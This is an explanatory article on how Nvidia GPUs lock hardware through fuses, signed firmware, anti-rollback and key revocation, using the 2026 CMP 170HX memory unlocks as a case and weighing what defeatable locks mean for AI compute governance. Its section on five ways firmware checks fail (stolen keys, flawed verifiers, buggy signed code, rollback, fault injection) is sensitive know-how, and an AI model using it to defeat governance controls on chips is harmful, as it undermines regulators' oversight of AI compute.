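# GPU memory locks and signed firmware: can they be defeated, and what does that mean for governing AI compute?

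## What are GPU locks, and who wants them?

A GPU lock is any measure that the maker of a graphics processing unit (GPU) takes to keep the chip's owner from using something the chip contains. GPUs were first made to draw images and now do much of the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI). Makers lock them mostly for commercial reasons, since locks let them sell one chip design as several products at different prices. Some proposals for governing AI would use the same mechanisms to enforce rules about who may run advanced chips and for what. How well these proposals could work depends partly on how well existing locks have withstood owners' attempts to defeat them.

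Nvidia's CMP 170HX shows the difficulty. Nvidia, the dominant designer of GPUs for data centres, released this cryptocurrency-mining card in 2021 with 8 GB of usable memory (another version had 10 GB). The 8 GB card physically holds close to 80 GB, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. In 2026 two separate unlocks let owners use most or all of it.

### The parts of a GPU

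A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The CMP 170HX uses a die called GA100, which Nvidia also uses in the A100, the data-centre AI chip it launched in 2020. GA100 is very large, at 826 square millimetres and 54.2 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2020). Identical processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs) do the arithmetic. A full GA100 has 128 SMs. The A100 uses 108, and the CMP 170HX, according to the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, uses 70.

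High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU die. The full GA100 design has six stacks, and the original A100 used five, for a total of 40 GB. An ordinary graphics card has separate memory chips on its circuit board, so a manufacturer can make a cheaper version by fitting fewer of them. With HBM, the amount of memory is set during packaging, so a finished package that Nvidia later assigns to a cheaper card still contains all its memory.

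Firmware is the low-level software that starts and configures a chip. A graphics card's start-up firmware is the VBIOS, the counterpart of a PC's BIOS. It is stored in a memory chip on the card. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* page, code on the GPU reads it to start several small controllers before the driver loads. The VBIOS also holds tables of information about the particular chip and board, which both the BIOS and the driver use, according to NVIDIA's *BIOS Information Table*. The driver is the program on the host computer that loads further firmware into the GPU and sends it work. The owner controls the host computer, and so can install a different driver.

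Makers disable parts of a die because they are defective or to keep a cheaper product from being too good, and it is hard to tell from outside which reason applies. Large dies often have manufacturing flaws, so makers sort them by their defects and sell the weaker ones with the bad parts disabled, which is called binning. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* cites the A100's 108 enabled SMs, about 85% of the full die, as a sign of how hard it is to make such a large chip without defects. Its predecessor, the V100, had about 95% of its SMs enabled, while the CMP 170HX has about 55%. Some of the CMP 170HX's shortfall is surely due to defects, but some of the disabled parts may work. Tom's Hardware, writing about the first of the 2026 unlocks, pointed out that an owner can't know in advance whether Nvidia disabled a given stretch of memory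 because it was faulty or to sell a smaller card.

### Four layers of locking

A maker can withhold a function at four layers, listed below generally from strongest to weakest. They differ in what an owner would have to change to get the function back.

The surest method is to leave the part out. No update will ever let a phone without a headphone socket play sound through one. Likewise, GA100 has no display engine, the circuitry that sends a picture to a monitor. Neither firmware nor a driver can supply one, and nobody can add one to a finished die. Leaving a part out is less final when it belongs on the circuit board, because anyone can buy a component such as a capacitor. Nvidia left a dozen capacitors off the CMP 170HX, and the card connects to its host computer through four data lanes, although the board has room for sixteen.

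A fuse is a bit in the chip that the maker can change once and nobody can change back. Makers routinely use fuses for binning. When one core of a desktop processor fails its factory test, for example, the maker blows the fuse for that core and sells the chip as a lower model. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* notes that nearly every processor and GPU of recent decades has contained fuses for this purpose. A fuse's irreversibility protects the maker only if blowing more fuses can never make the chip less restricted, and the researcher behind the second unlock says that on GA100 it can.

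Firmware can also disable a part that is present and undamaged. This is a weak lock on its own, because anyone who can edit the firmware or its settings can turn the part on. Some of AMD's Phenom II and Athlon II processors shipped with disabled cores, which owners could sometimes revive through the BIOS. Makers guard against this by signing the firmware. A digital signature is a number made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to check who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. On Nvidia's GPUs the most trusted firmware is signed, and the hardware itself verifies the signature, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* page. The iPhone applies the same principle to applications and will not install unauthorised ones. To get past a signed lock, an owner needs the maker's secret key or a flaw in the checking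 system.

The weakest layer is the driver, which can leave a capability of the GPU unused. Nvidia tried this in February 2021 with the GeForce RTX 3060, a card for gamers. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced for the company that the driver would detect the mining of Ethereum, then a popular cryptocurrency, and halve its speed. Nvidia's public relations director soon insisted that more than a driver limit was involved, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported. Even so, within a month Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the full limiter, which let some owners mine at full speed. Nvidia then changed future cards so that they would not work with the faulty driver, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* described, but cards already sold could still use it.

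Real products mix these layers. The CMP 170HX has missing board components, blown fuses and restrictive firmware. For any given function, only the layer that withholds it matters. The missing capacitors slow the card's connection to the host, but they don't block access to its hidden memory. Tom's Hardware attributes that restriction to firmware.

### Three purposes and three adversaries

Of the purposes a lock can serve, market division best fits the CMP 170HX. In early 2021 miners were buying up GeForce cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. Wuebbling presented the RTX 3060's limit and the new mining cards as a single policy to make the gaming card less attractive to miners and give them a product of their own. The person with a reason to break such a lock is the hobbyist, who owns the card, has the tools and time to work on it, and can publish whatever works. The motive is the price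 gap. Tom's Hardware reports that the CMP 170HX cost $4,300 new and had fallen to around $250 second-hand before the first unlock, while an 80 GB A100 still started at about $11,500. Other products have such locks too. TechRadar recalls that attackers used a related technique on the AMD-based computers in Tesla's cars to switch on features that Tesla charges for.

A company that locks chips to divide a market can probably tolerate some unlocking. It loses at most one sale per converted card, and businesses that run thousands of GPUs want a warranty and support, which modified mining cards lack. The lock has to make unlocking inconvenient for most customers, and it may do that for years after a few enthusiasts defeat it.

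Signed firmware also protects owners from malicious code, which most of them would welcome. The most trusted firmware on an Nvidia GPU can reach nearly everything on the chip, so an intruder who replaced it would have a foothold beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software does not check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Google, which uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The adversary here works through a network and never touches the card. The owner and the maker both want to keep this intruder out, and the owner deals with the physical threat by keeping the doors locked.

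The same check can both keep out intruders and restrict owners, because neither can change the firmware without the maker's key. The iPhone, for example, uses a single check on applications to block malware and to stop the phone's owner from installing anything Apple has not approved.

Locks that enforce a government's rule face the toughest adversaries. The CNAS report proposes mechanisms on data-centre AI chips that would let a user prove facts about a computation without exposing private data and, in some cases, would stop a chip from running without a valid licence. Mechanisms that report on or restrict a chip's use from within the chip or right beside it are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They must withstand a company or state that owns the chip, has it in a laboratory, and can afford specialists and extra chips to destroy in the attempt. CNAS defines an adversary as anyone who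 tries to get round the mechanism, including a firm evading a regulation.

The report distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the security needed depends largely on whether the owner minds being caught. If inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for the hardware to be tamper-evident, meaning that they can see if someone has altered it. If they can't visit, the hardware would have to be nearly tamper-proof, meaning almost impossible to alter. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these technologies are not normally built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

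A state laboratory can therefore almost certainly defeat any lock that one person with a second-hand card can defeat. Hobbyists' failure to defeat a lock is much weaker evidence that it would withstand a state laboratory, because hobbyists have less money, less equipment and less to gain.

People also disagree about whether anyone should build government-facing locks at all. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress in 2025 would have required export-controlled chips to verify their location, but it would not have mandated a kill switch, a means of disabling a chip remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Some policy experts objected even to location checks, both on privacy grounds and because they expected more intrusive controls to follow. In August 2025, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*,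 which argued that such features would be a gift to hackers. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company's executives over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported, so NVIDIA had to reassure customers in both the US and China.

Nvidia locks many of its own products, but it can distinguish those locks from the controls it objects to, which let someone else disable a GPU without the user's knowledge or consent. The buyer of a CMP 170HX, by contrast, paid for 8 GB and got 8 GB. This distinction is about who decides and when. It does not show that the underlying mechanisms are different, and both kinds of control need firmware that the owner cannot replace.

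### Why AI governance turns to chips

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips that supply its computing power, or "compute". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for it. Chips are physical objects, and capacity that one company is using is unavailable to others, whereas data and algorithms are intangible and, once published, can be copied at almost no cost. Training a leading AI model also takes thousands of chips or more, in data centres whose size and power consumption make them hard to hide.

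Chips can also be counted, and outsiders can measure each chip's specifications, such as operations per second, memory capacity and the speed of its connections to other chips. Counts made from outside are rough, though. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For most individual figures in Epoch AI's sales database, the top of the 90% confidence interval is about twice the bottom. A government that could require chipmakers to report their sales would get a more accurate count.

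Such a government would have few firms to ask. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could supply, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Those shares date from early 2024 or before, but the concentration persists. Epoch AI judges in *AI Chip Sales* that five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Ownership of that capacity has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

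Much of what Sastry and colleagues discuss needs no lock. A chip registry, or a rule that cloud companies report large training runs, works through paperwork and inspection. They would also exclude small-scale computing from regulation, partly to protect privacy. Locks have two uses. The first is to keep some control over chips after they are sold. Whoever possesses a chip generally decides who may use it, which helps a government while the possessor is a company within its reach, but not once the chip has been smuggled abroad. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are an attempt to keep some control at that stage. The second use is to keep counts of chips accurate. A regulator who sorts chips by their specifications relies on each chip staying as the maker configured it, and a card listed at 8 GB that can be turned into one with 80 GB would be misclassified.

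## How does a GPU decide which firmware to run?

A GPU keeps its maker's configuration only as long as the owner can't replace the firmware that enforces it. The owner controls the host computer and can write anything to the memory chip that holds the VBIOS, so the GPU has to check each piece of firmware before giving it any control over the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs do this with digital signatures, in a chain where each verified program checks the next.

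### The arithmetic of a signature

Nvidia signs its GPU firmware with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Nvidia picks two secret primes and multiplies them to get a number n. It then picks two more numbers, e and d, that undo each other. If you raise a number below n to the power d and take the remainder after dividing by n, then do the same to the result using e, you get back the original number. Nvidia publishes n and e, which together are the public key, and keeps d secret.

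To sign a file, the maker first computes its hash, h, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the hash. The signature s is then

s = h^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The chip computes the hash of the file for itself and accepts the file only if

s^e mod n = h

For an example with small numbers, take the primes 53 and 61, so that n = 3233, with e = 17 and d = 2753, and suppose the file's hash is 65. The maker computes 65^2753 mod 3233, which is 588, and ships 588 with the file. The chip then computes 588^17 mod 3233, using repeated squaring to keep the numbers manageable. Squaring 588 leaves a remainder of 3046. Three more squarings give 2639, 439 and 1974, the last of which is the remainder for 588^16. Multiplying 1974 by 588 leaves a remainder of 65, which matches the hash, so the file passes. If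 someone edits the file and its hash becomes 66, the old signature still gives 65 and the chip rejects the file.

An attacker who wants the edited file to pass needs a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by n. With n = 3233, this is easy because there are only 3,233 candidates to try. The attacker could also recover d by dividing 3233 by each prime in turn, which reaches the factor 53 on the sixteenth attempt, and then calculating d from the two primes in a line or two.

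Real keys are thousands of bits long to make both approaches hopeless. Nvidia's GPUs use 3,072-bit RSA keys, so n has about 925 decimal digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor a number of that size. Each signature takes up 384 bytes, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The hash has to be long too, because a signature covers only the hash, and an attacker who could build a malicious file with the same hash as a signed one could reuse the signature. Real schemes also add fixed padding to the hash before signing. Without it, multiplying two valid signatures would give a valid signature for the product of their hashes, which the maker never signed.

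### From fixed code to a running GPU

The check is only as trustworthy as the code that performs it, so the first checking code has to be stored where nobody can alter it. On Nvidia's GPUs, it is in the boot ROM, a read-only memory built into the silicon. The boot ROM belongs to a Falcon, one of several small processors on the GPU that handle security, start-up and power management. Most public information about Falcons comes from the documentation for nova-core, a newer open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. Fernandes (2025), an Nvidia engineer, wrote the account of Falcon in *Documentation* from public sources, so it is probably reliable, but it is an outline and not a full specification.

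Code on a Falcon runs at one of three privilege levels, called heavy-secure, light-secure and non-secure. On an Ampere GPU, the generation of the A100 and the CMP 170HX, start-up goes roughly as follows, according to the Linux kernel documentation:

1. After a reset, a Falcon loads a signed program called FWSEC from the VBIOS. The boot ROM checks its signature, and FWSEC then runs as heavy-secure code. It checks further start-up firmware and loads it onto other small processors, including the one that manages power.
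2. When the driver starts on the host computer, it has FWSEC set aside a protected region of the GPU's memory. Neither the host nor light-secure code can do this.
3. The driver passes another signed program, Booter, to the Falcon that handles security. The boot ROM checks Booter, which also runs as heavy-secure code.
4. Booter checks the main firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) and starts it as light-secure code.
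5. The GSP firmware then manages the GPU, doing much of the work that the driver on the host used to do.

The host supplies the firmware files at every stage but can't grant them privileges. It can send heavy-secure code to a Falcon for checking, but light-secure code normally has to be loaded by heavy-secure code that is already running. Once the protected region exists, only heavy-secure code can get into it.

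The order of the steps also matters. Courbot, an Nvidia engineer who worked on this process for Linux, describes how a signed loader copies firmware into protected memory, checks it there, and only then starts it. If the loader checked the firmware in ordinary memory before copying it, an owner could swap in a different file between the two steps.

Nvidia shortened the chain in Hopper and Blackwell, the data-centre generations that followed Ampere. A dedicated processor, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own checks before the driver loads. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* explains that the driver then sends the FSP one message containing the next firmware's location, its 384-bit hash, a signature and a public key. The FSP checks and starts that firmware, which checks and starts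 the GSP firmware. The FSP also manages some persistent settings, such as whether memory error correction and confidential computing (a mode that shields a user's data from whoever runs the machine) are on.

The chip has to check the public key that arrives with the firmware against something it already holds, because an owner could generate a new pair of keys, sign modified firmware with the secret one and send the public one along with it. NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept* describes this check for the company's Tegra chips, which go into cars and robots. Fuses in the chip store a hash of the correct public key, and the boot ROM rejects any key whose hash doesn't match. NVIDIA's GPUs presumably make an equivalent comparison.

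Storing a hash instead of the full key saves fuses. The Jetson Thor, an Nvidia chip for robots, can accept 16 different keys, and storing sixteen 3,072-bit keys in full would take 49,152 fuses. Instead, the device's builder hashes each key, hashes the 16 results together and stores only the final 512 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. The builder chooses the keys for a Thor device, but the buyer of an Nvidia GPU can't, because Nvidia has already decided whose signatures the GPU accepts.

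### Checking at writing and checking at start-up

Firmware can be checked when someone writes it to the card, when the chip starts, or both. Checking it at the time of writing prevents a bad file from replacing a working one. According to oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of the specification for Intel's programming interface, a user can't write firmware to an Intel device if the firmware's security version is lower than the device's.

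A check made when firmware is written is weak if it runs in software on the host, since the owner controls the host. Until 2023, for example, Nvidia's VBIOS-writing program refused a VBIOS meant for a different model of board. Hobbyists got past this by altering the program, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* reported. One altered program let owners move Nvidia-signed VBIOSes from one card to another, but despite the headline, its developer did not believe it could install a modified VBIOS.

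A check at start-up doesn't depend on how the file reached the card. Even if the owner bypasses the writing program and programs the memory chip directly, the boot ROM still checks the signed code before running it. But if the file fails this check, the card may not start. Nvidia's Tegra chips reduce this risk by storing up to four copies of their start-up firmware, so the chip can try another if one fails.

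A designer who wants both advantages can check twice. The CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes this approach for Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that chipmakers can build into their products. Software on the chip rejects an unacceptable update before installing it, and code in ROM makes the decisive check when the chip next starts.

### Shutting out old firmware

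Signatures on firmware normally don't expire. If Nvidia signs one version, finds a security hole in it and signs a corrected version, the flawed version still has a valid signature, so anyone who wants to exploit the hole can reinstall that version.

Anti-rollback mechanisms block older firmware by putting a version number in the signed part of each release and storing the minimum allowed version in fuses. According to NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, its vehicle chips stop and go into recovery if the file's number is below the fused number, and otherwise run the firmware. If the file's number is higher, NVIDIA recommends raising the fused number to match, which blocks all older releases.

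A counter that has to advance after the maker sells the chip uses up fuses quickly because it can't use ordinary binary. Going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would mean clearing a bit, which fuses don't allow. Such counters use one fuse per step instead, so 16 fuses allow 16 steps, whereas ordinary binary would reach 65,535. Nvidia's vehicle chips have 16 of these fuses for each of three Falcon processors. Nvidia also sets two or three fuses per Falcon at the factory. These can use ordinary binary because Nvidia writes their value only once. The chip adds the two numbers, which gives a maximum of 19 or 23 depending on the Falcon.

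The CHIPS Alliance recommends storing every step three times, because a fuse sometimes fails to register as blown. In its example, a 32-fuse field then holds only eight steps. After the last step, the chip still rejects firmware below the maximum, but the maker can no longer block firmware whose flaws it discovers later. To conserve steps, the specification lets a maker raise the version number without raising the minimum. A device could run version 10 while still accepting versions 7 to 9. This lets an owner go back if version 10 has problems, but it also lets an attacker go back to version 7.

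Blown fuses cannot be reset, so if a release accidentally raises the minimum too far, the only remedy is newer firmware with a high enough number. An attacker could also raise the minimum on purpose, leaving the chip with no firmware it will accept. To prevent this, NVIDIA's start-up software can disable further fuse-blowing before the operating system takes over, and Caliptra allows only code in ROM to advance the counters.

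Caliptra also has a fuse that disables anti-rollback when blown. The fuse is for development and manufacturing, and the CHIPS Alliance warns manufacturers never to blow it on a product they sell.

Protection against old, flawed firmware also depends on which program compares the version numbers. On NVIDIA's vehicle chips, the boot ROM checks the version of the next start-up program before running it. Falcon firmware checks its own version, and NVIDIA lists a check by whatever loads the firmware as still to be determined. With a self-check, the old firmware has to start running before it can stop itself, so the check doesn't help if the firmware's flaw takes effect first.

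Because of all this, owners can't reverse some updates. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, data centres that use Hopper GPUs with NVIDIA's confidential-computing features can't go back to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier after installing 1.8.0 or later. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, warns of a similar limit on the retimers, chips that clean up signals travelling between components. After one 2026 update, attempts to reinstall an earlier bundle fail for the retimers, even though both bundles contain the same version of their firmware. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation and doesn't say that security is the reason. Upgrades can fail too. Going straight from an old VBIOS to a recent one on the same server may produce an error about failed verification, when the actual cause is that the two use incompatible data structures. The administrator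 has to install an intermediate version first.

### Withdrawing a key

Anti-rollback doesn't help if someone steals the secret key, because the thief can sign new firmware with as high a version number as they like. The maker then has to revoke the key so that chips stop accepting anything signed with it.

A chip can only fall back on keys that were installed during manufacture. NVIDIA's *PKC Key Revocation* explains that Jetson Orin chips have room for three public keys, and a builder who wants to be able to revoke any of them must put all three in the fuses at that stage. The chip accepts firmware signed with any key that the builder hasn't revoked. The builder can revoke two of the keys but not the last, because a chip with no valid keys couldn't start. Anyone who steals the last key can therefore sign firmware for all of those devices for as long as they work. The Jetson Thor has 16 keys,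 so a builder is less likely to get down to the last one, but that key can't be revoked either.

Revoking a key also invalidates good firmware signed with it, so the builder has to replace that firmware first. A Jetson Thor keeps two copies of its start-up firmware and won't revoke a key that either copy still needs. An update over the network replaces one copy at a time, so the builder has to run it twice before revoking the key. Intel uses key revocation to prevent rollback on one family of programmable chips. Intel's *AN 933* (2020) explains that each signing key has an identifier with a matching fuse, and blowing the fuse makes the chip refuse everything signed with that key. This needs no separate version counter, but Intel has to use different keys for the releases it wants to keep and those it wants to cancel.

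### Five ways the check can fail

According to the US standards agency NIST (2018), a valid signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed and shows that nobody has modified it since. The identification is reliable only if the signer has kept the key secret. The signature doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs or that the chip checks the signature correctly.

An attacker can therefore defeat this arrangement if any one of five assumptions is false: that only the maker can use the secret key, that the checking code has no mistakes, that the approved code has no exploitable bugs, that the chip won't run older versions that had such bugs, and that the circuits carry out the check as designed.

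A stolen key is the most damaging failure, because a signature forged with it is indistinguishable from a real one. Every chip that trusts the key will accept firmware signed this way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1553.002 Code Signing*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, distinguishes the use of stolen keys from attacks that use invalid signatures and rely on nobody checking them. A government that could order the maker to sign firmware could also get it accepted by every chip that trusts the key.

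An attacker doesn't need the signing key if the verifier is flawed. The checking code might not fully check the padding around the hash, and so accept signatures that the maker never produced. It might also cover too little of the file. Comments in the 2025 *gpu* patches on the Linux kernel mailing list describe FWSEC as authenticating "critical areas" of the VBIOS, and an attacker can edit any area that no signature covers. Nvidia can replace a faulty Booter, but it can't rewrite the boot ROM of a chip it has already sold, so a flaw there lasts as long as the chip.

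Flaws in the signed code are probably the most common of the five, because there is so much more of it. An attacker can leave the firmware as Nvidia signed it and send it input that it handles badly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a related vulnerability in Nvidia's HGX and DGX servers, where a misconfigured VBIOS could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. INCIBE rates its severity as medium and gives a crash or outage as the likely result. Signed firmware can also contain ordinary bugs. Nvidia traced driver hangs on its DGX B300 servers, which appeared after about 60 days of continuous running, to a faulty counter in its own VBIOS.

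Old signed firmware can remain a problem after the maker fixes a bug. The fix protects only chips that install it, and a chip can still run the old version until its fused minimum rises above that version. Owners who want protection from intruders will install the update, but an owner who wants to defeat a lock can decline it and leave the fuses unchanged. Anti-rollback is therefore much better at protecting a willing owner than at restraining an unwilling one. The maker can press owners to update by making new drivers require new firmware, but an owner may be happy to keep the old driver too. RTX 3060 owners, for example, could keep the driver Nvidia released by mistake in 2021.

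The last route is fault injection, in which someone physically disturbs the chip to cause an error at the right moment. If the error occurs while the chip is comparing two hashes, for example, the chip might treat different hashes as equal. The modified firmware would then run even though the key is safe and the mathematics and code are correct. Makers can add sensors and repeat important checks, but changes to circuits or ROM help only future chips.

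Fault injection is also harder to spread than the other four. A stolen key or a software flaw can be turned into a file that anyone can download, whereas a fault generally requires equipment and access to each card. This requirement limits hobbyists more than it would a state. The obstacle can disappear if a fault on one card exposes code or secrets that reveal a flaw in all the others.

### The open-source driver that needs Nvidia's signature

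Signed firmware has also affected owners who only wanted to use their cards at normal speed. Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs, built largely by reverse engineering. Most Nvidia GPUs start at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it, which Linux developers call reclocking. Nouveau can reclock many older cards, up to and including the first Maxwell GPUs of 2014.

That changed with the second generation of Maxwell GPUs, released later the same year. These were the first to require signed firmware, according to a history by Dave Airlie of Red Hat, who maintains the graphics part of the Linux kernel (Airlie, in *nouveau*). Nvidia supplied Nouveau with signed firmware but left out the part needed for reclocking. The developers could write a replacement, but without Nvidia's signature it wouldn't have access to the controls it needed.

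Better documentation didn't solve the problem. Nvidia published technical documents covering memory clocks and power states for several generations of GPU, but TechRadar's *Nvidia gives a major boost to Nouveau open source driver for Linux* noted that Maxwell cards would still be stuck at their start-up speed. In April 2025, *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* (Ekstrand, 2025) announced a modern graphics driver for Maxwell and the two generations that followed it, but said most of these cards would stay at that speed forever. As of September 2026, Nouveau still sees "little hope" of reclocking for second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta.

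Nouveau, the open-source Linux driver, can run newer Nvidia cards at full speed. Nvidia's GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards have a GPU System Processor (GSP), and Nvidia lets Linux distributors ship the signed firmware for it. This firmware changes the clock speeds itself, so Nouveau doesn't have to. Nvidia kept control of the signing key but allowed the developers to use the firmware it had signed.

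This leaves Nouveau dependent on Nvidia's releases. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports Airlie's complaints that the firmware has no stable interface, that many of its functions are undocumented, and that each GPU needs two files of 20 to 30 MB. When the firmware changes, the driver must change too. In 2025 a user reported to Red Hat that a routine firmware package update had broken graphics acceleration on a recent Nvidia card, and Red Hat has since resolved the bug. In February 2026 Airlie was still adjusting Nouveau to work properly with one of Nvidia's GSP releases, partly by copying behaviour from Nvidia's open-source driver (Airlie, 2026).

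Driver support is also uneven among the newer chips. Kernel patches from January 2026, *gpu* (2026), add Turing to nova-core. The patches describe GA100, the die in both the A100 and the CMP 170HX, as still experimental in Nouveau and untested with nova-core.

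## How is installed memory kept out of use?

Signed firmware stops an owner from changing a GPU's settings, and on the CMP 170HX those settings hide most of the memory. Nvidia restricted how much of each memory stack the GPU can use, and on the 8 GB version apparently switched off one stack. Software on the host computer then detects only the smaller amount.

### How a stack connects to the die

Each HBM stack in the original A100 contains eight memory dies, according to NVIDIA, and holds 8 GB. A circuit on the GPU called a memory controller finds and fetches the data at a requested address. A full GA100 has twelve 512-bit controllers for its six stacks, so each stack has two controllers and 1,024 data lines. The stacks sit beside the GPU die because an ordinary circuit board couldn't easily carry thousands of lines.

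The number of lines and the speed of each one determine the bandwidth, which is how much data the GPU can read or write per second. With its five stacks, the original A100 has 5,120 lines. Its memory clock runs at 1,215 MHz and each line carries two bits per clock cycle. Dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives

5,120 × 2 × 1,215 million ÷ 8 = 1,555 billion bytes per second

or 1,555 GB/s. Capacity doesn't come into this calculation. A GPU that uses only an eighth of a stack's storage can still use all 1,024 of its lines.

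This suited a mining card, because miners needed high bandwidth but had little use for more than 8 GB. A GPU mining Ethereum had to read constantly from a table that took up between 4 and 5 GB in late 2021. The hardware news site KitGuru reported that a CMP 170HX made 164 million attempts per second at the mining puzzle. Each attempt reads 8,192 bytes from the table, so the card was reading 1,343 GB/s, close to the most its memory can deliver in practice.

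### Where the 8 GB comes from

TechPowerUp's database entry *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB* lists a 4,096-bit memory interface. At 1,024 bits per stack, the card has four stacks, and each supplies 2 GB if the 8 GB is split equally. TechPowerUp lists 5,120 bits for the 10 GB version, which means five stacks and again 2 GB from each. The 2 GB figure is an inference, since neither TechPowerUp nor Nvidia's description of GA100 gives the amount per stack.

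Speed tests support it. At the listed clock of 1,458 MHz, each stack can supply at most 373 GB/s, and four can supply 1,493 GB/s. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, an independent review of the 8 GB card with tests dated October 2023, measured 1,355 GB/s. Three stacks could supply only 1,120 GB/s, so at least four must be active. The reviewer's card also reported 32 MB of level-2 cache, a small, fast memory on the GPU die, while the A100 has 40 MB. Both figures come to 8 MB per active stack if the CMP 170HX uses four. (TechPowerUp lists 8 MB in total, which is probably a mistake.)

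The memory stacks hold much more than the cards use. Tom's Hardware reports that the 8 GB card uses the package of the 80 GB A100, and the 10 GB card uses that of the 40 GB A100. The 80 GB A100 has five stacks, so each holds 16 GB. The 8 GB card therefore seems to use an eighth of each of four stacks and none of the fifth. Full use of those four would give 64 GB, and the fifth would bring the total to 80 GB. The 10 GB card seems to use a quarter of each of five 8 GB stacks, which would give 40 GB if fully used.

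An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, gave the potential capacities as 64 GB for the 8 GB card and 80 GB for the 10 GB card. The later account fits the evidence better. The 10 GB card's memory runs at 1,215 MHz, the same speed as the original 40 GB A100's, and the 2026 unlocks reached 40 GB on that card. On the 8 GB card, they reached 64 GB at first and then 80 GB.

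A memory controller could hide part of a stack by ignoring part of each address. Addressing 2 GB takes 31 bits and addressing 16 GB takes 34, so a controller that left the top three bits unused would reach only an eighth of a 16 GB stack, but at full speed. Nvidia may use a different method, but the effect on capacity and bandwidth would be the same.

### From fuses to the number on the screen

Nvidia records a chip's configuration in fuses. GA100 has 16,384 of them, in an array of 512 by 32. Tom's Hardware reports that they cover sections of memory, individual SMs, the connection to the host and the video hardware. But a memory controller loses its settings when the power goes off, so the chip must reconfigure it at every start.

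The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Initialization (devinit)* describes the firmware's part in this, using Ampere as its example:

1. After a reset, FWSEC, the signed program that begins the start-up chain, launches a program called devinit on the GPU's power-management processor.
2. Devinit works through a script of settings stored in the VBIOS. They include the memory controller's timings, the clock speeds, the order in which parts of the chip receive power, and the handling of heat.
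3. FWSEC signals that the GPU is ready. The driver has to wait for this signal, and FWSEC has to open some of the GPU's registers (small stores for settings and status) before the host can even read them.

The documentation doesn't cover fuses. The firmware or the circuits must read them before the memory is ready, since otherwise two cards with the same VBIOS but different faulty parts would start up identically. Devinit also runs again when a computer wakes from sleep, so a change to the memory settings that lasted only until the next reset would have to be made again each time.

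The driver then reads the amount of memory from a value held in the GPU, rather than counting memory dies, as code in the Linux kernel shows. Once the GPU System Processor is running, its firmware also reports to the driver which region of memory is available. This region is normally a little smaller than the full memory. For one 24 GB card, the *gpu* patches give about 23.7 GB. Popple (2026), in *drm*, proposed letting programs read this usable size and noted that it can differ from the physical total because the firmware reserves some memory for itself.

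The reviewer's CMP 170HX reported 7,961 MB, which is 231 MB less than a full 8 GB (8,192 MB). The missing 231 MB is presumably an ordinary reserve of this kind, but the reported number does not distinguish that reserve from the tens of gigabytes that Nvidia disabled.

An owner could write a driver that ignores the reported memory size and requests an address at, say, 20 GB. The request wouldn't reach the hidden memory, because the memory controller would still be configured with the smaller layout. On a locked card, only privileged firmware can change that configuration.

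### The card as Nvidia sold it

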